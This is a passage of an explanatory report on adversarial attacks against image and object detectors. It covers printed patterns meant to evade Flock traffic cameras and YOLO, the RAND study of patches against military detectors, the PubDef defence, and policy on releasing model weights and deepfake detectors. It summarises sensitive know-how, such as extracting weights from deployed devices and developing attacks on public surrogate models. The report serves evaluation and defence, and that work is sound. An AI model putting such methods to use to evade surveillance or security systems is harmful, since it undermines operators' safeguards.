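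Swearingen had spent a year computing patterns at home in Kansas City. He first tried to beat individual open-source detectors, then trained a program to design patterns, test them against detectors and improve them. Press reports were enthusiastic. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he had run about 31 million tests and could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, the body-camera maker Axon and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) reported that the Flock camera recorded the car but its detection software "logged nothing".

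The project's own figures are more modest. The Italian site Assodigitale reports that the project ran its 31.7 million trials digitally, simulating the printing and filming, with full access to the models' weights. One of the 11 detectors was taken from a real camera, and the best pattern made it miss the object in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. The project reports a 90% miss rate on YOLOv5, a public detector. It has no single pattern that works against all 11 detectors.

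Both statements about the 11 detectors can be true. Swearingen could say he defeated them all if he found a pattern for each one. But a driver can wrap a car in only one pattern at a time and usually doesn't know which detector the next camera uses.

The 61.7% may also be too high because it is the best of many results. Suppose someone tests 1,000 patterns on 240 pictures each, and every pattern has a true miss rate of 50%. The best one would still have a measured miss rate of about 60% by luck. The tester could avoid this by choosing the winning pattern on one set of pictures and measuring it on another. None of the reports mentions a second set.

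There is even less evidence from the actual camera. Assodigitale notes that the project hasn't published the camera's alert logs, which would show whether it registered the car. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech account, adds that there was no independent audit and that the only documented physical demonstration was one test on one camera.

Donut Media's September video gave more detail. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. It is unclear whether these were the Def Con runs.

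Swearingen told Donut Media that the camera saves a photograph only when it is at least 75% confident of seeing a vehicle. The digital tests used a threshold of 25%. If both numbers are right, a pattern that lowered the confidence score to 50% would count as a failure in the digital tests but would stop this camera from saving a photograph. The digital results could understate what a pattern does to a Flock camera, although a printed wrap on a moving car usually works less well than a simulated one. Two detectors can also give quite different scores to the same car, so the thresholds are only loosely comparable.

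None of the accounts mentions a test with an ordinary busy wrap, or with plain sheeting over the body and windows, like the random-noise comparison that Thys and colleagues made. The camera failed only when the windows were covered, and a car with no visible windows looks less like a car whatever is printed on it. Such a test would therefore have been especially useful for showing how much the calculated pattern contributed.

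Flock's cameras may also make many mistakes when no one is trying to fool them. The city of Roseville, California, reported that its cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*. Misreading a plate is a different error from missing a car, but the figure shows why a test also needs several runs with the unwrapped car.

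Swearingen sells clothing printed with the patterns, so he has an interest in them working. Centrum.cz reports that his Kickstarter crowdfunding campaign raised over $40,000 against a goal of $5,000. He keeps the strongest patterns unpublished so that camera makers can't train their detectors on them, but this also prevents anyone else from checking them. Flock can still buy and photograph any clothing he sells.

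The project used public detectors for much of its work, which let Swearingen build and test his method before he had anything closer to the real target. Its most relevant result, however, came from a detector that somebody had extracted from a camera. As with NeuralHash and the models inside phone apps, people got the weights even though the maker had chosen not to publish them.

### A shirt for cameras whose software is secret

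Berlin police recently installed cameras that detect people and objects at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station, and have not said what software they run. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert had no copy of that software, so he ran YOLO on his own camera, because many such systems use a version of it. He used it to compute a blurry green and pink shirt pattern intended to evade detection.

In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of a camera. The screen showed a green box around him labelled "person". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He repeated this with the same camera and light, so the shirt very probably caused the change. He didn't try an ordinary flowery shirt, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the effect came from the pattern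 or simply from covering his body.

Weckert told Koebler that he can't claim the shirt works on the police cameras, only that it works on YOLO. His caution is reasonable because a pattern computed on one detector can fail on another. If the police use an unmodified YOLO model, though, he may have full access to it without knowing.

The police's silence therefore gives them some protection, but it also prevents everyone else, including Berlin residents, from testing how often the cameras mistake a sleeping person for an emergency.

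Weckert plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, and he will probably need one. The artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles in 2010 to confuse face detection, and Assodigitale reports that he now warns they no longer work. Koebler says many older anti-surveillance designs no longer work either. As with openpilot, an update can make an old pattern useless, but the public release of the new version also lets the artist design a new pattern against it.

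### How much a single success proves

One successful run proves that a failure is possible under the conditions of that run. For the NeuralHash collision, one run was enough, because anyone could compute the two hashes and see that they were equal.

A car passing a camera is different, since light, speed and angle vary. An attack that works 5% of the time will succeed on a single attempt once in 20 times. If 20 people each try such an attack once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

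1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If 20 people try an attack and one succeeds, that person has a good video and the other 19 have little to post. A viewer who sees only the video can't tell this attack from one that works every time.

In tests on commercial cars by Wang and colleagues, two combinations worked and 28 failed. If they had published only the two successes, the public would have seen a current car repeatedly miss a stop sign and might have concluded that printed patterns were a serious danger to that car.

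Some successes also stay hidden, because a burglar who gets past a camera has no reason to publish the method, and an operator may never learn that the camera missed someone. Publicised cases overstate how often attempts work and may leave out some of the most harmful attacks, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. They are mainly useful for showing which methods people have used, which in these three cases were extracting a private model and practising on a public one.

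### What attackers choose to do

Artists and hackers choose calculated patterns partly because the patterns are interesting, but criminals have no such reason. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper with three case studies from industry, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority.

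If that is right, publishing weights matters less than the laboratory results suggest, because most attackers wouldn't use them. But the argument is based on what defenders have seen attackers do, and attackers may compute gradients more often when it becomes easier. In 2022 someone still had to write the program, whereas commercial AI systems were enough to write the one behind the printed number-plate border that Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested.

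Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied a narrower case for the US Department of Defense in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. In their scenario, American aircraft and other sensors search for a valuable enemy vehicle, and AI systems sort through the camera images, radar images and radio traffic. The enemy wants the vehicle to go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the enemy must change something physical, because anyone who had broken into the American network could do far more harm than by altering a few pixels.

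The first experiment measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters, using a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10 that labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Each attack altered a picture by one step along the gradient of either the classifier itself or a substitute.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
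| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The attack with the weights lowered accuracy by only ten points more than the attack without them. Zhang and colleagues consider 18% accuracy bad enough to disrupt an operation, so keeping the weights secret would not have protected the system in this test. But the test was poorly suited to showing the value of the weights. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the attack without the weights had already done most of the possible damage. The test also used one-step attacks, which don't make full use of the weights and which Mao and colleagues found transfer unusually well. The gap could be much wider against a larger detector or with a smaller permitted change.

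For the second experiment, the researchers assumed full access. They trained three detectors on different collections of aerial pictures and computed patches to fool them. They printed the patches and fixed them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, then drove the Jeep around a property of scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet.

Patches pasted digitally into the images reduced detection to nearly zero with all three detectors. Printed patches had much less effect. From a height of about 100 feet, they could confuse a detector, which in one example drew two boxes on a Jeep instead of one. Above that height, they stopped working because the camera could no longer make out the pattern.

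This is because an object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. A pattern one metre wide that works at 100 feet would have to be 100 metres wide to look the same to the same camera at 10,000 feet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a useful patch might need to be the size of a football field, which is too large for a Jeep but might conceivably hide a building.

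Video makes hiding harder again. If a patch works in a share p of frames and the camera records r frames a second, the average time between correct detections is

1 / (r × (1 − p))

At 30 frames per second, a patch that fails in one frame out of 100 would let the system find the Jeep every 3.3 seconds on average, which is often enough to follow it.

Zhang and colleagues had trained two of the detectors in this test on scenes unlike the desert, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch. But the attacker had the exact weights, so a poor surrogate can't explain the attack's failure. A better-funded attacker might extend the range somewhat but couldn't make a distant camera record details smaller than its pixels.

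The result is weak evidence about attacks in a shop. A customer walks within a few metres of the camera, where a printed pattern is easy to see. The shop's camera is also fixed, so an attacker can learn its height and angle in advance, whereas the enemy in RAND's scenario doesn't know where the aircraft will be.

Zhang and colleagues also compared calculated attacks with cruder ones, most directly in the part on radio traffic. A program that identifies speakers by their voices was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under an attack computed from gradients, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The gradient attack was at a disadvantage because the researchers had designed it to fool a speech-to-text program instead. Even so, someone who wanted only to hide a speaker's identity would have had no reason to compute gradients.

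The crude method worked less well on radar. The researchers simulated small metal reflectors on top of vehicles, which show up as bright spots in a radar image. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The method would therefore have worked only until the other side noticed and retrained its detector. The bright spots would also have drawn attention to the vehicles.

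Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies, and that cheaper methods without AI often work better. They measured the second claim for voices. For the Jeep, they compared patches only with no patch, not with a tarpaulin or a camouflage net, so the claim rests mainly on how badly the patches did. They left decoys for later work, although making a decoy might be a more promising use of a pattern than hiding an object. A decoy, like a fake road sign, has to fool the detector only briefly, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

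They still advise the military to keep its models' weights and training data secret, because an enemy has to spend more for each piece it lacks. A team that builds on a public model gives up part of that protection.

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on speed, citing the Second World War, when each side repeatedly found ways to defeat the other's radar. The advantage went to the side that first noticed its equipment had been defeated and replaced it. They estimate that new software can reach an AI system within hours, while retraining staff takes weeks. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, which they say depends on luck and on how often someone checks the system's output by hand.

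## Defences and release policies

A company worried about transfer attacks can download the same public models as the attackers. It can compute attacks on those models, test its own product against these attacks and train the product to resist them. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a method for training image classifiers.

### Training against the models attackers can download

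Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to every public model built for the same task as the target. They also assume that the attacker can't train a model, perhaps for lack of labelled pictures or skill, and can't send the target many queries, because the operator would notice or block them. The attacker can still, with little effort, alter a picture until it fools a public model and then submit it to the target.

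The interaction between an attacker and a defender can be modelled as a game. The attacker chooses a public model and an attack method, and the defender chooses a model to deploy. The attacker wants the deployed model to make errors and the defender wants it to be accurate, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

In the simplest version, the defender trains a separate model against each possible attack. Suppose there are two public models, A and B. The defender's first model gets 90% of pictures right when the attack comes from A but only 50% when it comes from B, and the second does the reverse. A defender who always uses the first model will face attacks from B and get 50%. One who picks between the two at random for each picture will get 70% on average, whatever the attacker does. Sitawarin and colleagues calculated the best mixture for four real public models on CIFAR-10, which gave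 73.0% accuracy.

They got a better result by training a single model against all the attacks together:

minimise over θ: average of [ L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an ordinary picture, xᵢ is the same picture altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures. With equal weights, the model was between 90.4% and 96.3% accurate against each of the four attacks. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the ideal weights, but picking one attack at random at each training step worked about as well as any other method tested.

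In ordinary adversarial training, the developer has to compute new attacks as the model changes. Here the altered pictures come from other people's models, so the developer can compute them once and reuse them. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that this roughly halves the computation needed for a typical training run.

A defender can train against a few representative public models instead of all of them. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by how their developers had trained them: in the ordinary way, against corruption such as blur, or with one of two kinds of adversarial training. They trained against one model from each group, except on ImageNet, where they used three models because public models of one adversarial kind were hard to find. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the corruption group lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, while training against all 24 models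 instead of four raised it by only about one point. Adversarially trained models should be included because Awad and colleagues found that they make the best surrogates for attacking defended targets.

### How well it worked

Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to make 264 attacks, and scored each defence by its lowest accuracy against any of them.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, strongest attack | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, strongest attack |
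|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best earlier adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The last figure is 62% in the paper's abstract. PubDef reduced accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images by less than two percentage points, compared with about 17 for adversarial training.

The zeros in the first row suggest that undefended products are vulnerable. With the right public model and method, an attacker could make the classifier fail on every picture without having access to its weights. However, this scoring assumes the attacker knows which of the 264 attacks to use. Someone with a single try would have to guess, and most guesses failed in the tests on commercial cars.

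PubDef also resisted attacks that it hadn't been trained on. The ImageNet version was trained on attacks generated from three public models with one method, projected gradient descent. It classified 70.6% of images correctly under those attacks and at least 63.0% under each of the others tested. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks are more alike than researchers had thought.

### What PubDef leaves out

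PubDef gives no protection once an attacker has the model's weights, and a full-access attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. A company that sells cameras with the model inside is therefore relying on nobody extracting the weights. This is a poor design by Kerckhoffs's principle, because security depends on a secret that the owner can't easily replace.

An attacker who can make many queries can also defeat PubDef unless the operator adds another defence. Sitawarin and colleagues tested an attack that uses the classifier's scores, with and without random noise added to each submitted picture. The noise makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether a small change to the picture helped. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the larger of two noise levels.

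| Defence | Unaltered pictures | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |

With noise, PubDef is slightly ahead of adversarial training in every column. But the noise lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by seven points, so an operator who needs protection against query-based attacks loses much of PubDef's main advantage.

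The assumption that attackers can't train a model is also doubtful. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined and well-funded attacker could. Because their code is public, such an attacker could train a PubDef model and use it as the surrogate. This surrogate would probably share more weaknesses with a private PubDef model than an ordinary public classifier does, though they didn't test this.

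PubDef's biggest gap for cameras is that it covers only faint changes spread over a whole picture. Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test it against printed patterns or on detectors. In the closest equivalent for detectors, Winter and colleagues found that training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims protected a detector better than training on any single attack. Their benchmark also left out printed patterns.

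### Have later attacks weakened it?

Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks using four public models together did no better than the best single-model attack. Attackers have since found ways to use many models with less computation. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that draws on 20 public classifiers but uses a new random four at each step, so each step takes no more computation than with a fixed set of four. With one common attack method, this raised the average success rate from 72.6% to 88.4%. It also did better than the fixed set on Google's and Baidu's commercial services. The eight targets in the main test included four defended models but not PubDef, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255.

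*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests 23 attacks against 11 defences, including PubDef. Zhao and colleagues single out the failure of another defence, DiffPure, which cleans each picture with an image generator before classifying it. DiffPure's developers had reported that it beat adversarial training even against attackers with full access to the model, but it was surprisingly vulnerable to some transfer attacks. Zhao and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to attacks like those its developers used to build it. This is a reasonable worry about PubDef, which is trained on one attack method.

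*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) examines what happens when many products use defences of the same kind. The researchers computed attacks through one public purifier similar to DiffPure and tested them on pipelines with other purifiers. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of only 4 levels. The researchers conclude that a company gains little by keeping its choice of purifier secret or by switching among several at random. But they used the same classifier throughout, so the attacker always had access to it. The result therefore applies to products whose classifier is public, and the test didn't measure how well the attack would work if the classifier were private too.

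PubDef isn't among the defences in that paper either. These later results make its 63% figure look less reliable, but none of them gives a lower one. A company considering PubDef should rerun the test with the newer attacks, which it can do with public models.

### Measures outside the model

Sitawarin and colleagues intend PubDef to be one of several layers of defence. In their conference slides, secret weights stop full-access attacks, monitoring and randomness stop repeated queries, and PubDef deals with transfer attacks. The table relates the common measures to the earlier cost model, where F is the development cost, c is the cost of a trial, p is the chance that a trial succeeds and d is the chance of being caught after a failure.

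| Measure | Effect on the attacker | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | Raises F and usually lowers p | Someone extracts the weights, or a public model is close enough |
| Hidden scores | Requires more trials, so the total spent on c rises | Some attacks need only the final answer |
| Query monitoring | Raises d | The attacker hides among harmless queries or tests on a copy |
| Several sensors | Lowers p | One trick fools them all, or the alarm requires them to agree |
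| Undisclosed fine-tuning | Raises F and lowers p | The public parent's weaknesses survive, or the attacker tries several parents |

Keeping a model's weights secret works best when the model stays on the company's own server, because people can often extract a model that ships inside a product, as Sun and colleagues did with phone apps.

Hiding a model's confidence scores makes query attacks need more queries, but it doesn't stop attacks such as RayS, which use only the model's final decisions. Hiding scores is most useful together with monitoring, because each extra query is another chance to notice the attacker.

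A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose an intruder wearing a printed pattern gets past a camera half the time and a heat sensor one time in five. If the two failures are independent and either sensor can raise the alarm, the intruder gets past both 10% of the time. If the intruder keeps trying and each failed attempt has a 50% chance of ending in capture, adding the heat sensor cuts the chance of eventually getting through from 67% to 18%.

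The rule for combining the sensors matters just as much. An operator who wants fewer false alarms may require both sensors to detect a person before the alarm sounds. The intruder then needs to fool only one of them and succeeds 60% of the time, more often than against the camera alone. Two cameras running the same public detector are a poor pair under either rule, because a pattern that fools one will often fool the other.

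If a developer doesn't disclose which open model it fine-tuned, an attacker has to guess. In the phone-app tests by Huang and colleagues, attacks were much less successful when the guess was wrong. A wrong guess mattered much less for the stronger attacks on products built from CLIP.

A company might also hide whether it has defended its model at all. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, estimated how much this secrecy helps, using nine attacks and 181 classifiers. Attackers do best when their surrogate model and the target are either both defended or both undefended, so they benefit from knowing whether the target is defended.

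For one attack on ImageNet, a defended target made errors on 36.41% of pictures when the attacker knew that it was defended. A company could lower this to 36.07% by using an undefended model about a fifth of the time, so that the attacker couldn't be sure whether the target was defended. Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, secrecy never lowered the error rate by more than 1.04 points, and in seven it didn't lower it at all. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. Their figures support this, but the harm is so small that a company could tell its customers that it uses a defence without much worry. They didn't measure the harm from revealing which defence it uses or which public model it started from.

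A single theft of the weights disables all the layers in the slides, because query monitoring and PubDef both stop working once the weights leak. A vendor that expects customers to extract its model may do better with adversarial training, which makes the model less accurate in everyday use but preserves some of its resistance after a leak.

### Who should have a deepfake detector?

People have debated access most openly for deepfake detectors, the classifiers that try to tell AI-generated images and video from real ones. Newsrooms want them for checking footage, but forgers also want them for testing their fakes. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes how making a detector more accessible also makes it easier for forgers to evade.

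The paper's analysis draws on three one-hour workshops with ten people from the media, technology companies, research and human rights work, so it offers informed judgement rather than measurements. It ranks detectors by how far their developers expose them. The most exposed is a model published with its weights, followed by a service that anyone can query almost without limit. The least exposed is a closely guarded tool that a few forensic experts might use on a single video that could affect millions of lives.

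Leibowicz and colleagues also sort forgers by skill. Some can invent a way around a detector, some can probe one and combine methods that others have published, and some need a finished app. Publishing a detector's weights probably helps the second group most, and they can then build apps for the third. A public detector may also help people who build image generators, since one common way to train a generator is to adjust it until a detector classifies its images as real.

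Keeping a detector's weights private doesn't stop forgers from attacking it, because they can train a substitute model and develop the attack on that, as Carlini and Farid did. But without the weights, forgers can't check whether a picture fools the detector before they post it, unless the developer lets anyone submit pictures for testing.

Leibowicz and colleagues found no single best policy. They doubt that governments could enforce rules on who may have a detector, because attempts to restrict strong encryption software failed. They also argue that obscurity is not always bad, since fraud prevention often depends on a period of secrecy.

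*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises recommendations from a 2020 deepfake-detection competition to delay the public release of detector code. Selected organisations would get the code immediately, the research papers would be published, and everyone else would get the code after six to twelve months. The delay would do little to stop a skilled group, which could rebuild the detector from the papers. It would hold back people who can run code but not write it. It would also do less harm than a permanent restriction, because a detector loses value anyway as new image generators appear.

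Developers released tools for detecting AI-generated content in different ways in 2025. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that had offered free deepfake checks during the 2024 American election, closed in January and made its technology open source. In May, Google announced SynthID Detector, a website that looks for the invisible watermark Google adds to its own generated content, and first offered it to testers and a waiting list of journalists and researchers. Later that year, Google widened access by letting anyone check a picture for the watermark through its Gemini app, but kept the detector on its own servers. Google's tool is also narrower than TrueMedia.org's, since it can't recognise fakes from generators that don't add the watermark.

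### Open release and graded access

The best argument for open release is that outsiders can check whether developers' claims are true. Outsiders tested Apple's claims about NeuralHash once they had the network, and Zhao and colleagues tested the claims DiffPure's developers had made. When a vendor tests its model privately, buyers have no such independent check.

Open models also make results easier to compare. PubDef's test used defended models from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks classifiers by how well they resist attack, so other researchers can repeat it with a new attack or defence. If every developer kept its models private, defenders would lose the public models that PubDef needs for training. A company using PubDef benefits from other people's releases but can't publish its own model without losing the protection.

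Small users gain the most from an open release, because a local newspaper or a two-person camera company can't train a good model itself and may not get into a programme for approved users. Leibowicz and colleagues raise this point about journalists and civil-society groups outside the largest technology companies. Under graded access, someone has to decide who is trustworthy, and will find it easier to approve a national broadcaster than an unknown fact-checker in a small country.

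The case for graded access to a model is stronger when an important system runs that exact model, few similar models are public, and the people who need the model are few enough to vet. A new detector for forged identity documents might meet all of these conditions. Its developer could let approved testers examine the weights, offer everyone else a limited number of queries, and publish the results of attacks. A new general-purpose detector trained on everyday photographs meets none of these conditions, unless it resists attack in a way that existing models don't.

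An approved user can also end graded access by leaking the model files, which the developer can't take back. Developers who adopt this policy should plan for a leak, for instance by deploying a different version of the model from the one testers receive.

### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act makes the company that sells the finished system responsible for its resistance to attack. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must address attacks that include adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components. The article sets no minimum score, so a provider can't tell from it whether a score of 63% under attack would be enough.

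Many of the systems in the earlier experiments fall outside this duty. The high-risk list includes remote face recognition and safety components of critical infrastructure, but a camera that only counts a shop's customers would not normally qualify. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle-safety law.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption ends when someone puts the system on the market or into service for a high-risk use. A company that builds a face-recognition product on a public detector therefore has to meet all of Article 15's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and is responsible for weaknesses that come from the detector. The detector's publisher usually doesn't have to meet those requirements, and the Act doesn't require publishers of most free and open-source components to sign an agreement to help the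 company comply.

Providers of high-risk systems must also tell their customers what level of robustness to expect and what might reduce it. Disclosing that a model has a defence should weaken its security very little, judging by the figures from Fenaux and colleagues.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

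In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exporting certain satellite and aerial image-analysis software to any country except Canada. The rule covered only programs with a graphical interface in which a user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle, and the program then adjusts those examples for scale, colour and rotation, trains a neural network on them and searches other images for the same object.

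The export regulations don't apply to most software that its developer has published without restrictions on further distribution. A company would have needed a licence to sell a program covered by the rule to one customer in France, but it could have posted the program online for anyone to download without one. The rule could slow the sale of private tools, but it gave the government no control over open releases.

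The department used a temporary category for this control. Controls in that category last one year unless extended, and the department extended this one in 2021 and 2022. The normal three-year limit ran out in January 2023. After that, the category's rules allowed the control to continue only if a senior official published a finding that national security or foreign policy required it. Without such a finding, the software returns to the general class of goods that need no licence for most destinations.
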